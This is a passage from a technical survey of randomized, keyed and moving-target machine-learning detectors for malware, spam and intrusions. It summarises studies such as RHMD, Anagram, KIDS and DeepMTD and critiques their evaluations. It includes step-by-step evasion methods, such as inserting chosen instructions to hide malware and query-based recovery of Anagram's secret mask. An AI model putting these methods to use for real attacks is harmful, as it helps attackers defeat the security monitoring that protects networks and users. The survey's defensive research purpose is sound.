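Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested a uniform mix of three DVERGE networks. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the images built against another network. If every attack could fool only one of the three, the mix should be right roughly two-thirds of the time. The averaging attack left it with 43.4% accuracy and the new attack with 14.9%, so the same change to an image must often have fooled two or all three networks. Fixed ensembles of DVERGE networks have the same weakness.

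Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, had already shown how to compute strong attacks on random mixes of classifiers by treating the problem as a game. The attacker repeatedly finds the best change against a weighted set of the classifiers, then gives more weight to those that have resisted so far.

An attacker who sees only labels can average over the detector's random choices by repeating queries. If a sample evades one of two equally likely members, the chance that ten queries all return the same label is only about 0.2%, so ten queries are usually enough to recognize such a sample. A search that repeated every query ten times would need ten times as many queries as one against a fixed detector. That may stop an attacker whose queries are expensive or easy to notice, but not one who can query freely.

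In a 2026 experiment by Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues, evading a fixed ensemble took more queries than evading a single SVM in 65.5% of cases. Choosing members at random raised the share to 78.1%. The attack did not repeat its queries, however, so the increase might be smaller against one that did.

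## Randomized malware detectors and their tests

A hardware malware detector reads low-level processor events, such as which instructions a program executes, and classifies the program again every few thousand instructions. These repeated classifications give the defender many chances to switch between detectors at random. Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues (2017) built such a system in *RHMD*, after showing that an attacker can easily copy and evade a single hardware detector.

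### Copying and evading one detector

Khasawneh and colleagues ran 3,000 malicious and 554 benign Windows programs, recording each for up to 5,000 system calls or 15 million instructions. Each detector used one of three sets of features: the mix of instructions, the distances between successive memory addresses, or events such as taken branches. The defender trained on 60% of the programs, and the attacker used the rest to build and test a copy of the detector.

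The attacker had a machine with a similar detector but saw only its labels. To find out which features the detector used and how many instructions it examined at a time, the attacker trained copies with different settings and compared their labels with the detector's. The labels matched most often when a copy had the same settings as the detector. A neural network could copy the simpler detectors, which used logistic regression, with less than 1% error.

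The attacker then inserted instructions that do not affect what the malware does. Random instructions did not help, but the attacker could use the copy of the detector to find the instruction that lowered the score most. Inserting that instruction once before every jump or branch hid most malware from the logistic regression detector and made the programs about 10% larger and slower. Against a neural network, inserting two instructions at each point hid the malware about 80% of the time.

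The slowdown matters because an attacker who doesn't care about speed could run a mostly normal program that does the malicious work a little at a time. Khasawneh and colleagues acknowledge that no detector of this kind could catch such a program, and they assume an attacker who needs speed, for example to send spam.

When the defender retrained the detectors on evasive malware, logistic regression caught more of it but missed more unmodified malware. A neural network learned to catch both, but the attacker could copy and evade the retrained network too. After seven rounds of evasion and retraining, the network could no longer learn to separate malware from benign programs. Each round also slowed the malware further, and Khasawneh and colleagues note that the slowdown might have become unacceptable.

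### Switching among up to six detectors

RHMD picks one of its detectors at random for each stretch of instructions, or window. The smallest version has two detectors with different features, and the largest has six, which combine the three feature sets with two window lengths. Each detector is equally likely to be picked, so the accuracy on ordinary programs is the average of the detectors' accuracies.

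An attacker's copies of RHMD became less accurate as RHMD used more detectors, even when the attacker combined all the feature sets. With six detectors, the copies had an error of about 25%. Malware modified using these copies could no longer evade RHMD effectively, and versions of RHMD with more detectors resisted it better.

However, Khasawneh and colleagues chose the inserted instructions to change the instruction mix, so some of the resistance may come from members that watch memory addresses or other events, which this attack did not target. The attacker also trained a single model to imitate the whole ensemble and did not try to work out each member separately.

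Adding three detectors with the same window length to an open-source processor increased its area by only 1.72% and its power use by only 0.78%. Khasawneh and colleagues did not measure the six-detector version, but expected a second window length to add little overhead because the detectors could share most of their circuits.

RHMD reaches a verdict on a program by averaging its decisions over many windows. This improves accuracy but makes the verdict more predictable. Suppose the members flag a piece of modified malware in 40% of windows on average. Over 1,500 windows, they will nearly always flag between 37% and 43%. If the rule requires alarms in half the windows, the malware will pass almost every time, much as it would with a fixed ensemble.

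### The learnability theorem

Khasawneh and colleagues support RHMD with a theorem from Vorobeychik and Li's work on randomized classification. Let pⱼ be the probability of choosing detector j, eᵢ the error rate of detector i, and Δᵢⱼ the share of ordinary inputs on which detectors i and j disagree. The theorem says that an attacker can learn a copy efficiently, but that even the best copy has an error e of

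minᵢ Σ pⱼΔᵢⱼ ≤ e ≤ 2 maxᵢ eᵢ

where the sum covers every detector j other than i. A fixed detector has no such lower limit, so an attacker with enough queries may be able to copy it almost perfectly.

For two equally likely detectors with error rates of 10% and 20%, the paper gives a range of 15% to 40% for the copy's error, but that range does not follow in general. Vorobeychik and Li showed that the best copy's error for two equally likely detectors is half the share of inputs on which they disagree. In this example, that error is lowest, at 5%, when the better detector's mistakes are all among the other's, because the two then disagree on 10% of inputs. It reaches its maximum of 15% only when their mistakes never overlap, so that they disagree on 30%.

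With three or more detectors, the theorem's lower limit holds only if the attacker can do no better than copy one of them. Suppose three equally likely detectors each misclassify a different 10% of inputs. A copy of one detector would disagree with the randomly chosen detector 13.3% of the time, compared with 10% for a copy of their majority vote.

The members' average error rate is also an upper limit on the error of the best possible copy, because a model that labeled every input correctly would disagree with the randomized detector only when the chosen member was wrong. If 25% was the lowest error an attacker could achieve against six detectors, those detectors must have been wrong in at least a quarter of windows on average. Khasawneh and colleagues accept this trade-off and recommend mixing simple, fairly inaccurate detectors, relying on the average over many windows to make up for their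 mistakes.

### A poor copy can be good enough

Errors in an attacker's copy of a randomized detector don't necessarily protect the detector from evasion. The copy's unavoidable errors occur where the detector's members disagree, but the attacker is looking for a sample that every member labels benign. The detector always gives the same answer on such samples, so this is the easiest part of its behavior to learn.

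If two equally likely detectors disagree on 30% of ordinary windows, any copy an attacker makes will be wrong at least 15% of the time. But the malware will still pass every time if a few extra instructions move it to a region that both detectors classify as benign. An attacker might also copy a detector perfectly and still fail to evade it, because the necessary changes would make the malware too slow.

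Khasawneh and colleagues' better argument for RHMD is that each additional detector shrinks the region that all the detectors classify as benign, so the attacker has to change the malware more to reach it. But this is an argument for diversity, and it would apply equally to a veto vote among the same detectors.

Khasawneh and colleagues also concede that an attacker who knows which detectors RHMD uses can defeat it by evading each one in turn. They confirmed that this works, but left it out of their threat model because the attacker has to insert many instructions. RHMD's protection therefore depends heavily on attackers not knowing its detectors. They suggest preparing a large set of detectors and changing which ones are in use, but leave this to future research.

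### How many combinations an attacker must guess

Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020), in *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, tried a similar design on a Raspberry Pi 3, whose processor has 20 performance counters. Each counter records one type of event, such as cache misses. There are 6,195 ways to choose one to four counters for a detector. A defender could deploy any group of two or more of the resulting detectors, which gives about 7.6 × 10¹⁸⁶⁴ possible groups.

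Kuruvila and colleagues conclude that an attacker has practically no chance of guessing the right group. But an attacker can succeed without identifying it exactly, by making a change that evades every detector in use, and the tested system chose between only two.

The attack ran malware together with harmless code that caused extra branch and cache misses. The table shows what Kuruvila and colleagues call precision, which they describe as a measure of how much malware is detected.

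| Type of detector | Before the attack | After the attack | With random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 74.2% | 54.0% | 72.4% |
| Neural network | 72.1% | 51.0% | 73.2% |

Random choice restored detection to about its original level. However, the attack targeted the original detector, and one of the two new detectors used neither of the counters that the attack was designed to raise. The test therefore shows mainly that an attack on one set of counters may not work on another. Kuruvila and colleagues report that the defense also resisted stronger versions of the attack.

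### Noise from a lower voltage

A single detector can also be random if its calculations contain random errors. *Stochastic-HMDs* (Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, 2021) proposed causing such errors by lowering the processor's supply voltage without slowing its clock. Some calculations then do not finish in time and produce wrong bits, so the detector can score the same program differently each time.

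In the later version of *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam and colleagues measured the effects of lowering an Intel processor's voltage. Lowering it by 103 to 145 millivolts caused errors in multiplications, depending on the numbers involved, and the affected bits varied when the processor repeated the same calculation. Additions and subtractions were unaffected. For the malware tests, the researchers simulated these errors in software.

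The tests used 3,000 malicious and 600 benign programs. At a fault rate of 10%, the detector's accuracy on unmodified programs fell by about two percentage points. The table shows results for an attacker who had the defender's training data. "Agreement" is how often the attacker's copy gave the same answer as the detector, and "evasion" is how often malware that evaded the copy also evaded the detector.

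| Attacker's copy | Agreement, ordinary detector | Agreement, noisy detector | Evasion, ordinary detector | Evasion, noisy detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99% | 86% | 84% | 5.9% |
| Logistic regression | 92% | 76% | 72% | 9.7% |
| Decision tree | 92% | 70% | 33% | 6.2% |

An attacker with different training data did slightly worse. The paper's headline figure is that the noisy detector catches more than 94% of evasive malware, but this applies to attacks based on a neural network. The detector catches about 90% when the attack is based on the logistic regression copy in the table.

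These are large improvements, but a better attacker could probably have copied the detector more accurately. In the 2021 tests, the detector was 92.7% accurate without noise, so it was about 91% accurate at a fault rate of 10%. A model that gave every program its true label would agree with the noisy detector about 91% of the time, more often than any copy in the table. Attackers could train on true labels, since they know which of their own programs are malicious, and could also repeat each query and use the most common answer, but the attack that Islam and colleagues describe does neither.

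In the 2021 version, the detector became harder to copy as the fault rate rose, but evasive malware got past it more often because the detector became worse at recognizing malware in general. Islam and colleagues consider fault rates above 20% impractical.

The later version also tested RHMD, which Khasawneh had helped design. The noisy detector caught more than 53% of the evasive malware that RHMD missed when switching randomly among six detectors. The noisy detector also needs only one model, and lowering the voltage cut power use by about 15%. But the right voltage differs between chips and depends on temperature, and the defender must keep malware from changing it. The rest of the system also has to run at normal voltage to avoid errors.

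### Removing features at random

Random errors can also come from the input. In *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016) randomly set some of each program's features to zero before a neural network classified it, in both training and use. If x is the list of features and I is a random list of zeros and ones, the network receives x ⊙ I, in which each feature is multiplied by the matching entry of I.

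The test used 14,679 malicious and 17,399 benign programs, each described by 10,000 yes-or-no features from Windows activity logs. The attacker knew the network and could add up to ten features to each malicious program but could not remove any.

| Detector | Accuracy without attack | Altered malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| 10% of features removed | 95.2% | 36.5% |
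| 50% removed | 93.2% | 51.4% |
| 80% removed | 93.1% | 62.3% |
| 90% removed | 90.9% | 64.9% |
| Adversarial training | 92.7% | 26.1% |
| Adversarial training and 80% removed | 94.8% | 68.8% |

Removing 80% of the features more than doubled detection under attack, with almost no loss of accuracy. On average, only two of the attacker's ten added features would reach the network, but so would only a fifth of the malware's original features. If the network simply added up weighted features, it would behave on average like a fixed detector with every weight cut to a fifth, and the added features would offset the same proportion of the evidence as before. A neural network is more complicated, but by the same reasoning, much of the apparent protection could come from the attacker's choice of features.

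Wang and colleagues argue that attackers cannot calculate the gradient because they do not know which features the defender will remove. Their attacker therefore guesses one random selection of features and builds the sample for that selection. An attacker could instead average the gradient over many selections, the method that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used to defeat other random defenses. The detection rates in the table are therefore probably too high for a detector facing an adaptive attack.

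Random feature removal did much worse in a later comparison of several defenses, *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019). The published comparison appears to use just 398 Android apps described by 330 permissions. With random feature removal, the detector missed 85.6% of malware even without an attack, while the ordinary network missed 11.7%. An attack that added the most useful features evaded both detectors every time, but adversarial training reduced its success rate to 27.5%.

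Some attacks did much worse against random removal than against the ordinary network. One evaded the ordinary network every time but succeeded in only 13.7% of cases with the defense. The defended detector missed far more of the unmodified malware, 85.6%, so the result is hard to interpret as resistance to evasion. Podschwadt and Takabi say that results with this defense varied a lot. The test mainly shows that removing features can ruin a detector that has few of them.

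### Choosing different trees for every input

Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, combined random choice with training that makes the members less alike. In an ordinary random forest for spam, they found that 9 of the 57 features appeared in at least 80 of the 100 trees. An attacker who changes those features can affect most of the votes at once. Their method has four steps:

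1. Train an ordinary forest and measure how strongly each feature separates malicious from benign samples. For a question in a tree, this is |a − b| × s, where a and b are the shares of malicious samples on its two sides and s is the share of all training samples that reach it.
2. Train a second forest that is less likely to use the strongest features. The method multiplies each feature's usual selection score by e^(−rd/c), where d is its average separation, c is the cost of changing it and r controls the size of the penalty.
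3. Group the trees into clusters so that trees in different clusters have few features in common.
4. For each input, choose a few trees at random from every cluster and let them vote.

Suppose half the training emails reach a question that splits them into a group with 90% spam and a group with 10% spam. The separation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the feature's average separation is also 0.4, and r = 1.5 and c = 1, then the method multiplies the feature's selection score by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

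Clustering also guarantees some protection against attackers who can change only a few features. If each feature appears in at most l clusters and the defender chooses q trees from each cluster, changing k features can affect at most k × l × q votes. With five trees from each of ten clusters and l = 2, each change can affect at most 10 of the 50 votes, so an attacker would need to change at least three features to get a unanimously flagged email past a majority vote. The guarantee is weak if the most useful features appear in nearly every cluster.

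Yang and Chen tested the method on 4,601 emails and on 45,390 network connections described by 14 features. The attacker first probed the detector with 50 malicious samples, replacing features with their average benign values until each sample passed. The attacker then changed features in new samples, starting with the features that had most often been the last ones replaced before a sample passed.

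| Test | Ordinary random forest | Yang and Chen's method |
|---|---|---|
| Spam: evasion with up to 4 changes | 64% | 35% |
| Spam: average changes needed | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Network traffic: evasion with up to 3 changes | 95% | 55% |
| Network traffic: average changes needed | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The method caught nearly as much unmodified spam and malicious traffic as the ordinary forest did. Yang and Chen report only that false positive rates stayed below 10%, so the rates could still differ greatly between the detectors.

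Random choice produced only part of the gain. On the spam data, choosing trees at random made evasion harder than the new training method did alone. On the network data, evasion took about the same number of changes on average with or without random choice, possibly because trees built from only 14 features inevitably overlap.

Yang and Chen also tested an attacker with full knowledge of the trees, who succeeded more often but still found the order of changes by trial and error, using more samples. Kantchelian and colleagues had already shown how to compute the smallest change that evades a fixed tree ensemble. A similar calculation covering all the trees the defender might choose would be a harder test.

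## Detectors with a secret key or secret features

The secret in a keyed detector might determine which features the detector reads, how it splits up an input, or how it transforms an image before classifying it. The secret stays fixed until the defender changes it, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting a blocked file, as they might with a randomized detector. But every answer depends on the same secret, so the attacker can combine what many answers reveal about it.

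The idea comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) applied this principle to intrusion detection by adding a key to the algorithm of an ordinary anomaly detector. Ashfaq, Ali and colleagues argue in *Revisiting anomaly detection system design philosophy* that a cipher's security depends on its key, while an anomaly detector relies on logic and features that are trivial to estimate.

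Keeping the design itself secret does not necessarily help. Vendors of commercial intrusion detectors often don't publish their attack signatures, but *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures* (2005) describes a tool for working out how these products match signatures, and uses the results to create attacks that evade detection.

*Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks* (Pastrana Portillo, 2014) describes an attack designed without querying the target detectors. The targets were four detectors of malicious web requests, each trained with a different learning algorithm. The attacker knew the features and had similar traffic, but did not know the algorithms. The attacker trained a substitute on that traffic and found that the number of times the letter "i" appeared seemed important. Changing every "i" to a capital "I" got an attack past all four detectors, which had all caught the original.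 Hiding the algorithms did not prevent this evasion, but the defender could stop it by converting all text to the same case.

### What a secret needs to work like a cryptographic key

A cryptographic key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) aims for the same property in an image classifier, with a public algorithm and an exponential number of possible keys. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) sets the stricter condition that the key should be at least as unpredictable as the input.

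Having many possible keys does not secure a detector if its answers reveal information about the right one. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, but an attacker who could rule out half of the remaining values with each yes-or-no query would need only 128 queries. Good ciphers give attackers no practical way to do this. A detector is harder to protect because it must give similar answers to similar inputs to recognize new malware. An attacker can learn about one part of the secret at a time by changing an input slightly and seeing whether the answer changes.

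Partial knowledge of the key must also be useless to an attacker. Decrypting a message with a key that is wrong in one bit normally produces gibberish, but an attacker who knows most of a detector's secret features may be able to change enough of them to evade it.

*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020) gives a theoretical example of how a classifier's answers can leak its secrets. It constructs an artificial classification problem that involves many cryptographic keys, and considers classifiers too small to store them all. An attacker can query such a classifier to find out which keys it stores, then choose an attack that fools it. This works even though the keys are as strong as those in ordinary cryptography.

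### How Anagram models network traffic

Wang, Parekh and Stolfo (2006) designed *Anagram*, a network detector, to resist the kind of blending attack that had evaded PAYL, their earlier system. PAYL relies on byte frequencies, whereas Anagram records every distinct sequence of n bytes in normal traffic without counting how often each appears. With n = 5, the text "GET /index" contains the sequences "GET /", "ET /i", "T /in" and so on.

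A packet's score is the share of its sequences that were not in the training traffic:

score = (number of new sequences) / (total number of sequences)

Anagram also has a list of sequences from known attacks and viruses. A new sequence that is on this list counts five times, so the score can exceed 1.

Wang and colleagues trained Anagram on 90 hours of traffic to a university web server and tested it on the next 72 hours of traffic and six real attacks. Using five-byte sequences and no list of known attacks, it detected all six at a false positive rate of about 0.006% of packets. They counted an attack as detected if Anagram flagged at least 80% of its packets.

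They also adapted the blending attack to Anagram by padding the attack packets with long web addresses from the target site. Anagram detected every version, because at least 15% to 20% of the sequences in each packet still came from the attack code. The false positive rate rose to about 0.1% in the worst case. These results did not depend on a secret.

### Anagram's secret mask

An attacker might still lower the score by adding more padding or spreading the attack over more packets. To make this harder, each Anagram sensor can use a secret mask, a random pattern of zeros and ones that it repeats along the packet. The sensor joins the bytes at the zeros into one part and the bytes at the ones into another, scores each part, and uses the higher score.

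Suppose a packet contains 1,000 sequences, of which 60 are new. Without a mask, its score is 6%. If the mask divides the packet into two equal parts and all the new sequences end up in one of them, that part's score is 60/500, or 12%. To keep both scores low, the attacker has to spread the attack code and the padding evenly over the two parts, which is difficult without knowing where the parts are.

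Cutting up a packet also destroys some of its normal sequences and creates new ones where the pieces meet. Wang and colleagues therefore made every run of zeros or ones in the mask at least 10 bytes long and kept each part no more than twice the size of the other. They tested ten random masks for each sequence length. The false positive rate needed to catch all the attacks was similar on average with and without a mask, but it varied more with one.

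They assumed that attackers could not learn the mask without first breaking into the sensor, but did not test this against an attacker who tried. The number of possible masks is also small by cryptographic standards. With 100 positions and runs of at least 10, there are only about 4.5 million ways to divide a packet into two parts, so the mask is equivalent to a key of about 22 bits.

### Recovering the mask

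*Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) showed that an attacker who can submit chosen inputs for a short time can recover the mask. Pastrana Portillo, who worked on that study, describes the attack in detail. The attacker sends packets to the detector and learns only whether it considers each one normal or anomalous. The attack uses a byte that is rare in normal traffic, such as a control character:

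1. Take a normal packet and replace its first ten bytes with the rare byte. All ten positions belong to the same part, because every run in the mask is at least ten bytes long.
2. If the packet becomes anomalous, restore the original bytes one at a time, starting from the tenth, until it is normal again. One more rare byte in this part will now make the packet anomalous.
3. Place a single rare byte at each position in the rest of the packet in turn. The answer is "anomalous" when the position belongs to the same part and "normal" when it does not, so each change in the answer marks a border.
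4. Start again from the first position that does not yet belong to a known part, and continue until the whole mask is known.

This sometimes misses a border, because adding a rare byte to a sequence that is already new does not change the score. The attacker therefore repeats the process with several packets and accepts a border if at least half of them indicate it.

Pastrana Portillo tested the attack on a new implementation of Anagram, using masks of 128 to 256 bytes that divided packets into two to seven parts. With 40 packets, the attack recovered masks with two to four parts almost perfectly and got 4% to 8% wrong on average for masks with more parts. With ten packets, it still did well on two-part masks but got more than half wrong for the others.

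According to the thesis, the attack with 40 packets took 40 to 120 seconds and an average of 100 to 6,000 queries. The lower query figure is hard to reconcile with the method, since the first part alone places a byte at each of 128 positions in 40 packets, which takes more than 5,000 queries. The thesis also plots the number of queries on a scale that goes up to 400,000, so some runs may have needed far more than 6,000.

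The attacker finds the borders one by one, so the number of queries does not depend directly on how many masks are possible. A longer mask requires more queries but does not make the search exponentially harder.

### How the mask can help the attacker

Joining separate pieces of a packet creates unfamiliar sequences even in harmless traffic, so the defender has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms. An attacker who knows the mask can exploit the higher threshold by placing attack code at the borders between pieces, where the detector will split it. The split also breaks up strings on Anagram's list of known attacks.

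Pastrana Portillo demonstrated this with a short malicious script. The threshold was 0.55 with a two-part mask, and lower without one.

| Version of the attack | Score without a mask | Score with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| With ordinary padding | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| With padding arranged around the mask | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Without a mask, Anagram would have caught the last two versions. With the mask, the version designed around it passed easily, and the version with ordinary padding also passed, scoring just below 0.55. In this example, the mask helped even an attacker who did not know it. This is only one attack on one mask, and other masks might require a smaller increase in the threshold, but it shows that a secret can make a detector weaker than it would be without one.

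Pastrana Portillo suggests using a different random mask for every packet, possibly with a different number of parts. That would stop the recovery attack, because there would be no fixed mask to recover. It would also turn Anagram into a randomized detector, so an attacker could resubmit a packet until it got a favorable mask. The thesis does not include a test of how this change would affect detection.

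The attack also requires access that many attackers lack. An outside auditor might be able to test the detector freely for a while, but someone attacking a live network would need a way to find out which packets raised alarms, such as an insider or a measurable difference in response times. Pastrana Portillo does not claim that the attack is practical on live networks.

### KIDS and its key

KIDS, which Mrdovic and Drazenovic introduced in 2010, splits the contents of a packet into words and learns which words are normal. The secret key is the set of byte values that separate the words. If the separators are "=" and "&", the text "user=anna&id=7" contains the words "user", "anna", "id" and "7". If the only separator is "n", the words are "user=a" and "a&id=7". An attacker who does not know the separators cannot tell which words the detector will extract, and so does not know what padding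 will look normal.

Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, found that recovering the key is "extremely simple" for an attacker who can send requests and get feedback on them. They developed attacks for two settings with different assumptions about the attacker, and both needed few queries. They concluded that KIDS lacks the security properties its designers claimed.

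The design of KIDS helps explain why. Its key determines which of the 256 byte values are separators, so there are up to 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. But an attacker who can test each byte value separately needs only 256 tests to recover the key. The attacker might do this by putting the byte between two common words. If the byte is a separator, the detector reads two familiar words, and if not, it reads one long unfamiliar word.

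### Keyed transformations of images

Much of the later work on keyed classifiers has been on images. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) argues that most defenses have no equivalent of a cryptographic key to give the defender an information advantage. It proposes a multi-channel classifier that uses a secret key in both training and operation.

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each image just before classification. The method is public, and the defender can replace the key by retraining the model. The threat model allows attackers to study the model and guess the key, but not to see the model's output for images transformed with the correct key. Attackers broke Anagram and KIDS using that kind of feedback, so success under this threat model would not show that the key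 resists such probing.

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* assumes a stronger attacker, who can see the classifier's output but not its internal calculations. It also acknowledges that keeping a key secret may not be easy given the power of modern computers.

### A different model for each customer

When a vendor sells the same detector to every customer, attackers have an incentive to find one evasion that works against all of them. If each customer's detector has a different key, an evasive sample might work only against the detector it was developed on. This could be useful even if attackers can break every key.

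*Sitatapatra* (2019) applies this approach to image classifiers, building different mathematical functions into the networks as keys. According to the paper, an attacker who can observe one system's inputs and outputs can still evade that system with standard methods. But the altered images no longer transfer to a system with a different key. The defense therefore mainly protects against low-effort attacks on many customers at once, rather than against an attacker determined to fool one of them.

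*The Taboo Trap* (2018) detects altered images by checking whether a network's internal values go outside the limits learned in training. The choice of values and limits can serve as a key. A vendor could use different keys in its cheaper mass-market product and its industrial product, so that attacks developed on the first would not work on the second. It could also change the key after an attack.

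Separate keys are harder to provide than one shared key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* describes giving every self-driving car its own key, but notes that training would be more complex than for one shared model. *Sitatapatra* considers individual keys impractical for mass-market devices that cost a few dollars each. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) also gives each model its own key, but starts from an existing trained model. It presents this as a defense for the growing number of models that run on users' own devices, where an attacker may be able to compromise one copy.

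Results for images may not carry over to malware detectors, because separately trained detectors can still rely on the same features. For example, most files built to evade one version of PDFrate also passed a majority vote in the other. A vendor would therefore need to measure transfer between its customers' models rather than assume different keys prevent it.

Attackers who cannot reuse a sample can still reuse a method. Each Anagram sensor can have its own mask, but the same recovery program works on all of them. If developing an attack takes effort D and breaking each key takes effort q, attacking N customers takes D + Nq, compared with D + q if they all share a key. Separate keys discourage mass attacks if q is high, but add little protection if breaking a key takes two minutes and the attacker can query freely.

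### How long a secret lasts

For several years, no published research broke the secrets of Anagram or KIDS, but this is little evidence of their strength. Once researchers probed the detectors with suitable inputs, they recovered Anagram's mask in minutes and KIDS's key with a small number of queries.

On a live network, an attacker may be limited by how fast they can send queries without attracting attention. At one query a minute, 6,000 queries take about four days and 400,000 take about nine months. Many of the packets sent to recover Anagram's mask raise alarms, so the defender may notice the attack and change the mask.

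Replacing the secret is easier in Anagram than in the block-wise image defense. Anagram tests both parts of a packet against the same model of normal traffic, so the defender can switch to a new mask without retraining, although the threshold may need adjusting. The block-wise defense requires retraining the classifier for every new key.

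## Detectors that rotate or regenerate their models

Moving-target defenses try to change the detector before an attacker can finish studying it. Network defenders used this idea earlier, for example by changing computers' addresses so that attack traffic goes to the wrong place.

### Static, hybrid and dynamic defenses

Rashid and Such classify defenses by what can happen when someone submits the same input again:

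- A static defense always gives the same answer. Majority and veto voting among fixed members are static.
- A hybrid defense gives the same answer until some condition is met, such as a certain number of queries. It then changes its models, and the answer may change too.
- A dynamic defense can give a different answer on the next submission, because it may use a different model.

These labels describe how a defense is meant to work. In operation, a dynamic or hybrid design may hardly ever change its answers.

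### Colbaugh and Glass's rotating filters

Colbaugh and Glass (2012), in *Proactive Defense for Evolving Cyber Threats*, began by examining how spammers adapt. Between January 2001 and July 2003, they found, the average features of spam moved steadily toward those of legitimate mail, which hardly changed. Slides by Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, report the same pattern for phishing and malware, with malicious samples moving toward benign values in 28 of 30 cases.

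Colbaugh and Glass proposed two responses. The first was to predict the attacker's next adaptation and train a filter against it. Without retraining, this filter lost almost no accuracy over four years, while an ordinary spam filter became much less accurate. The second was to make the filter harder to predict. The defender trains classifiers by the random subspace method, uses only one at a time, and chooses the active one uniformly at random whenever a switch is allowed.

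They proved that using each classifier with equal probability is optimal if every classifier works well before attackers study it and much worse afterward. If the defender used the most accurate classifier more often, attackers would have more chances to study it. According to the 2013 slides, equal probabilities are also optimal if the classifiers are equally good, and remain nearly optimal when these conditions hold only approximately.

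To simulate an attack, Colbaugh and Glass shifted the features of every malicious sample by the same vector a. For a linear classifier with weights w, the attacker chooses a to maximize

Σ loss(yᵢ, wᵀ(xᵢ + a)) − α‖a‖³

The first term is the classifier's total error on samples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and the second penalizes large shifts, which might spoil the spammer's message. A smaller α allows a stronger attack.

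The spam test used two filters, each with 10 of 20 features. Against an attack the size of the largest in the real data, the rotating filters were about 90% accurate, compared with about 65% for a single filter using all the features. When the attack was 1.5 times as large, the figures were about 80% and 54%. Choosing the more accurate filter two-thirds of the time gave worse results than choosing each with equal probability, especially against strong attacks.

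On network traffic, the rotating classifiers stayed above 90% accuracy while the single classifier fell to 50%, no better than guessing. However, the attack formula models only one linear classifier, so an attacker who chose the shift to fool both classifiers in the rotating pair might have done better.

The theorem determines which classifier to use next but not how often to switch. Colbaugh and Glass continued this work in *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries* (2013). In a later project, *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2016), Sandia National Laboratories planned to have people experienced in simulated attacks try to evade an intrusion detector, and to use their behavior to model how attackers react.

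### DeepMTD: retrained copies of one network

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, designed a system for devices such as driver-assistance cameras, later called DeepMTD. Like separate keys for each customer, it is meant to stop one attack from working on every copy of a product. Each device makes its own networks from the one installed at the factory:

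1. Add random noise to every parameter of the factory network.
2. Retrain the result until its accuracy stops improving.
3. Repeat to produce N networks, such as 20.
4. Run each input through the networks and return the most common label. If no label gets more than a set share of the votes, flag the input as a possible attack.
5. When the device is idle, train new networks to replace the oldest ones.

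Song and colleagues assume that the attacker has the factory network and its training data but not the new networks. In their preliminary tests, images built against the factory network fooled a newly trained one 7% to 17% of the time. When they tested attack images on 20 new networks, the networks gave different classifications for 51% of the images, and almost none of the other images fooled any network.

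These attacks used the smallest change that fooled the original network. Larger changes transferred more often, though people would notice them more easily. An attacker could also follow the same procedure to make similar networks and build images that fool many of them. Song and colleagues therefore call the new networks only "quasi-secret".

### Morphence: a new pool after a set number of queries

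*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) also starts from one base network, but it replaces its models after a set number of queries. It makes a pool of n models by adding noise to the base network's parameters and retraining each copy on differently transformed images, then trains some of the copies to resist attacks. The most confident model in the pool answers each query, and the next pool is ready before the current one is replaced.

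The query limit cannot be arbitrarily low, because the next pool has to be ready in time. Each pool always gives the same answer to the same input. Under the confidence rule, an attacker may also need to fool only one model. If three models classify a file as malicious with 80% confidence and the fourth classifies it as benign with 90% confidence, the file passes.

Against all five attacks tested on two image datasets, Morphence did better than a single network trained to resist attacks. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) adds a detector for inputs that look unlike the training data. It sends those inputs to models trained to resist attacks and the rest to models that are more accurate on ordinary images. This should help when attack images look unusual, but an attacker could try to make them resemble the training data.

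### MTDeep: a random choice based on a game

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) keeps the networks fixed and chooses one at random for each input. To set the probabilities, the defender measures each network's accuracy on ordinary images and under each attack on a list, and estimates what share of users are attackers. A game-theoretic calculation then finds the probabilities that give the best overall result, assuming attackers know them and respond with the most effective attack on the list.

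The table shows the accuracy of three networks on handwritten digits after a one-step attack on one of them.

| Network that answers | Attack on convolutional network | Attack on simple network | Attack on recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 11.6% | 47.5% | 74.7% |
| Simple | 36.4% | 2.0% | 38.1% |
| Recurrent | 35.7% | 24.1% | 9.7% |

If every user is an attacker, the best single network is the convolutional one, which is right 11.6% of the time under its worst attack. Choosing a network uniformly at random raises this accuracy to 24.5%. The best probabilities are about 67% for the recurrent network, 27% for the convolutional one and 6% for the simple one. They raise it to 29.2%, so most attacks still succeed.

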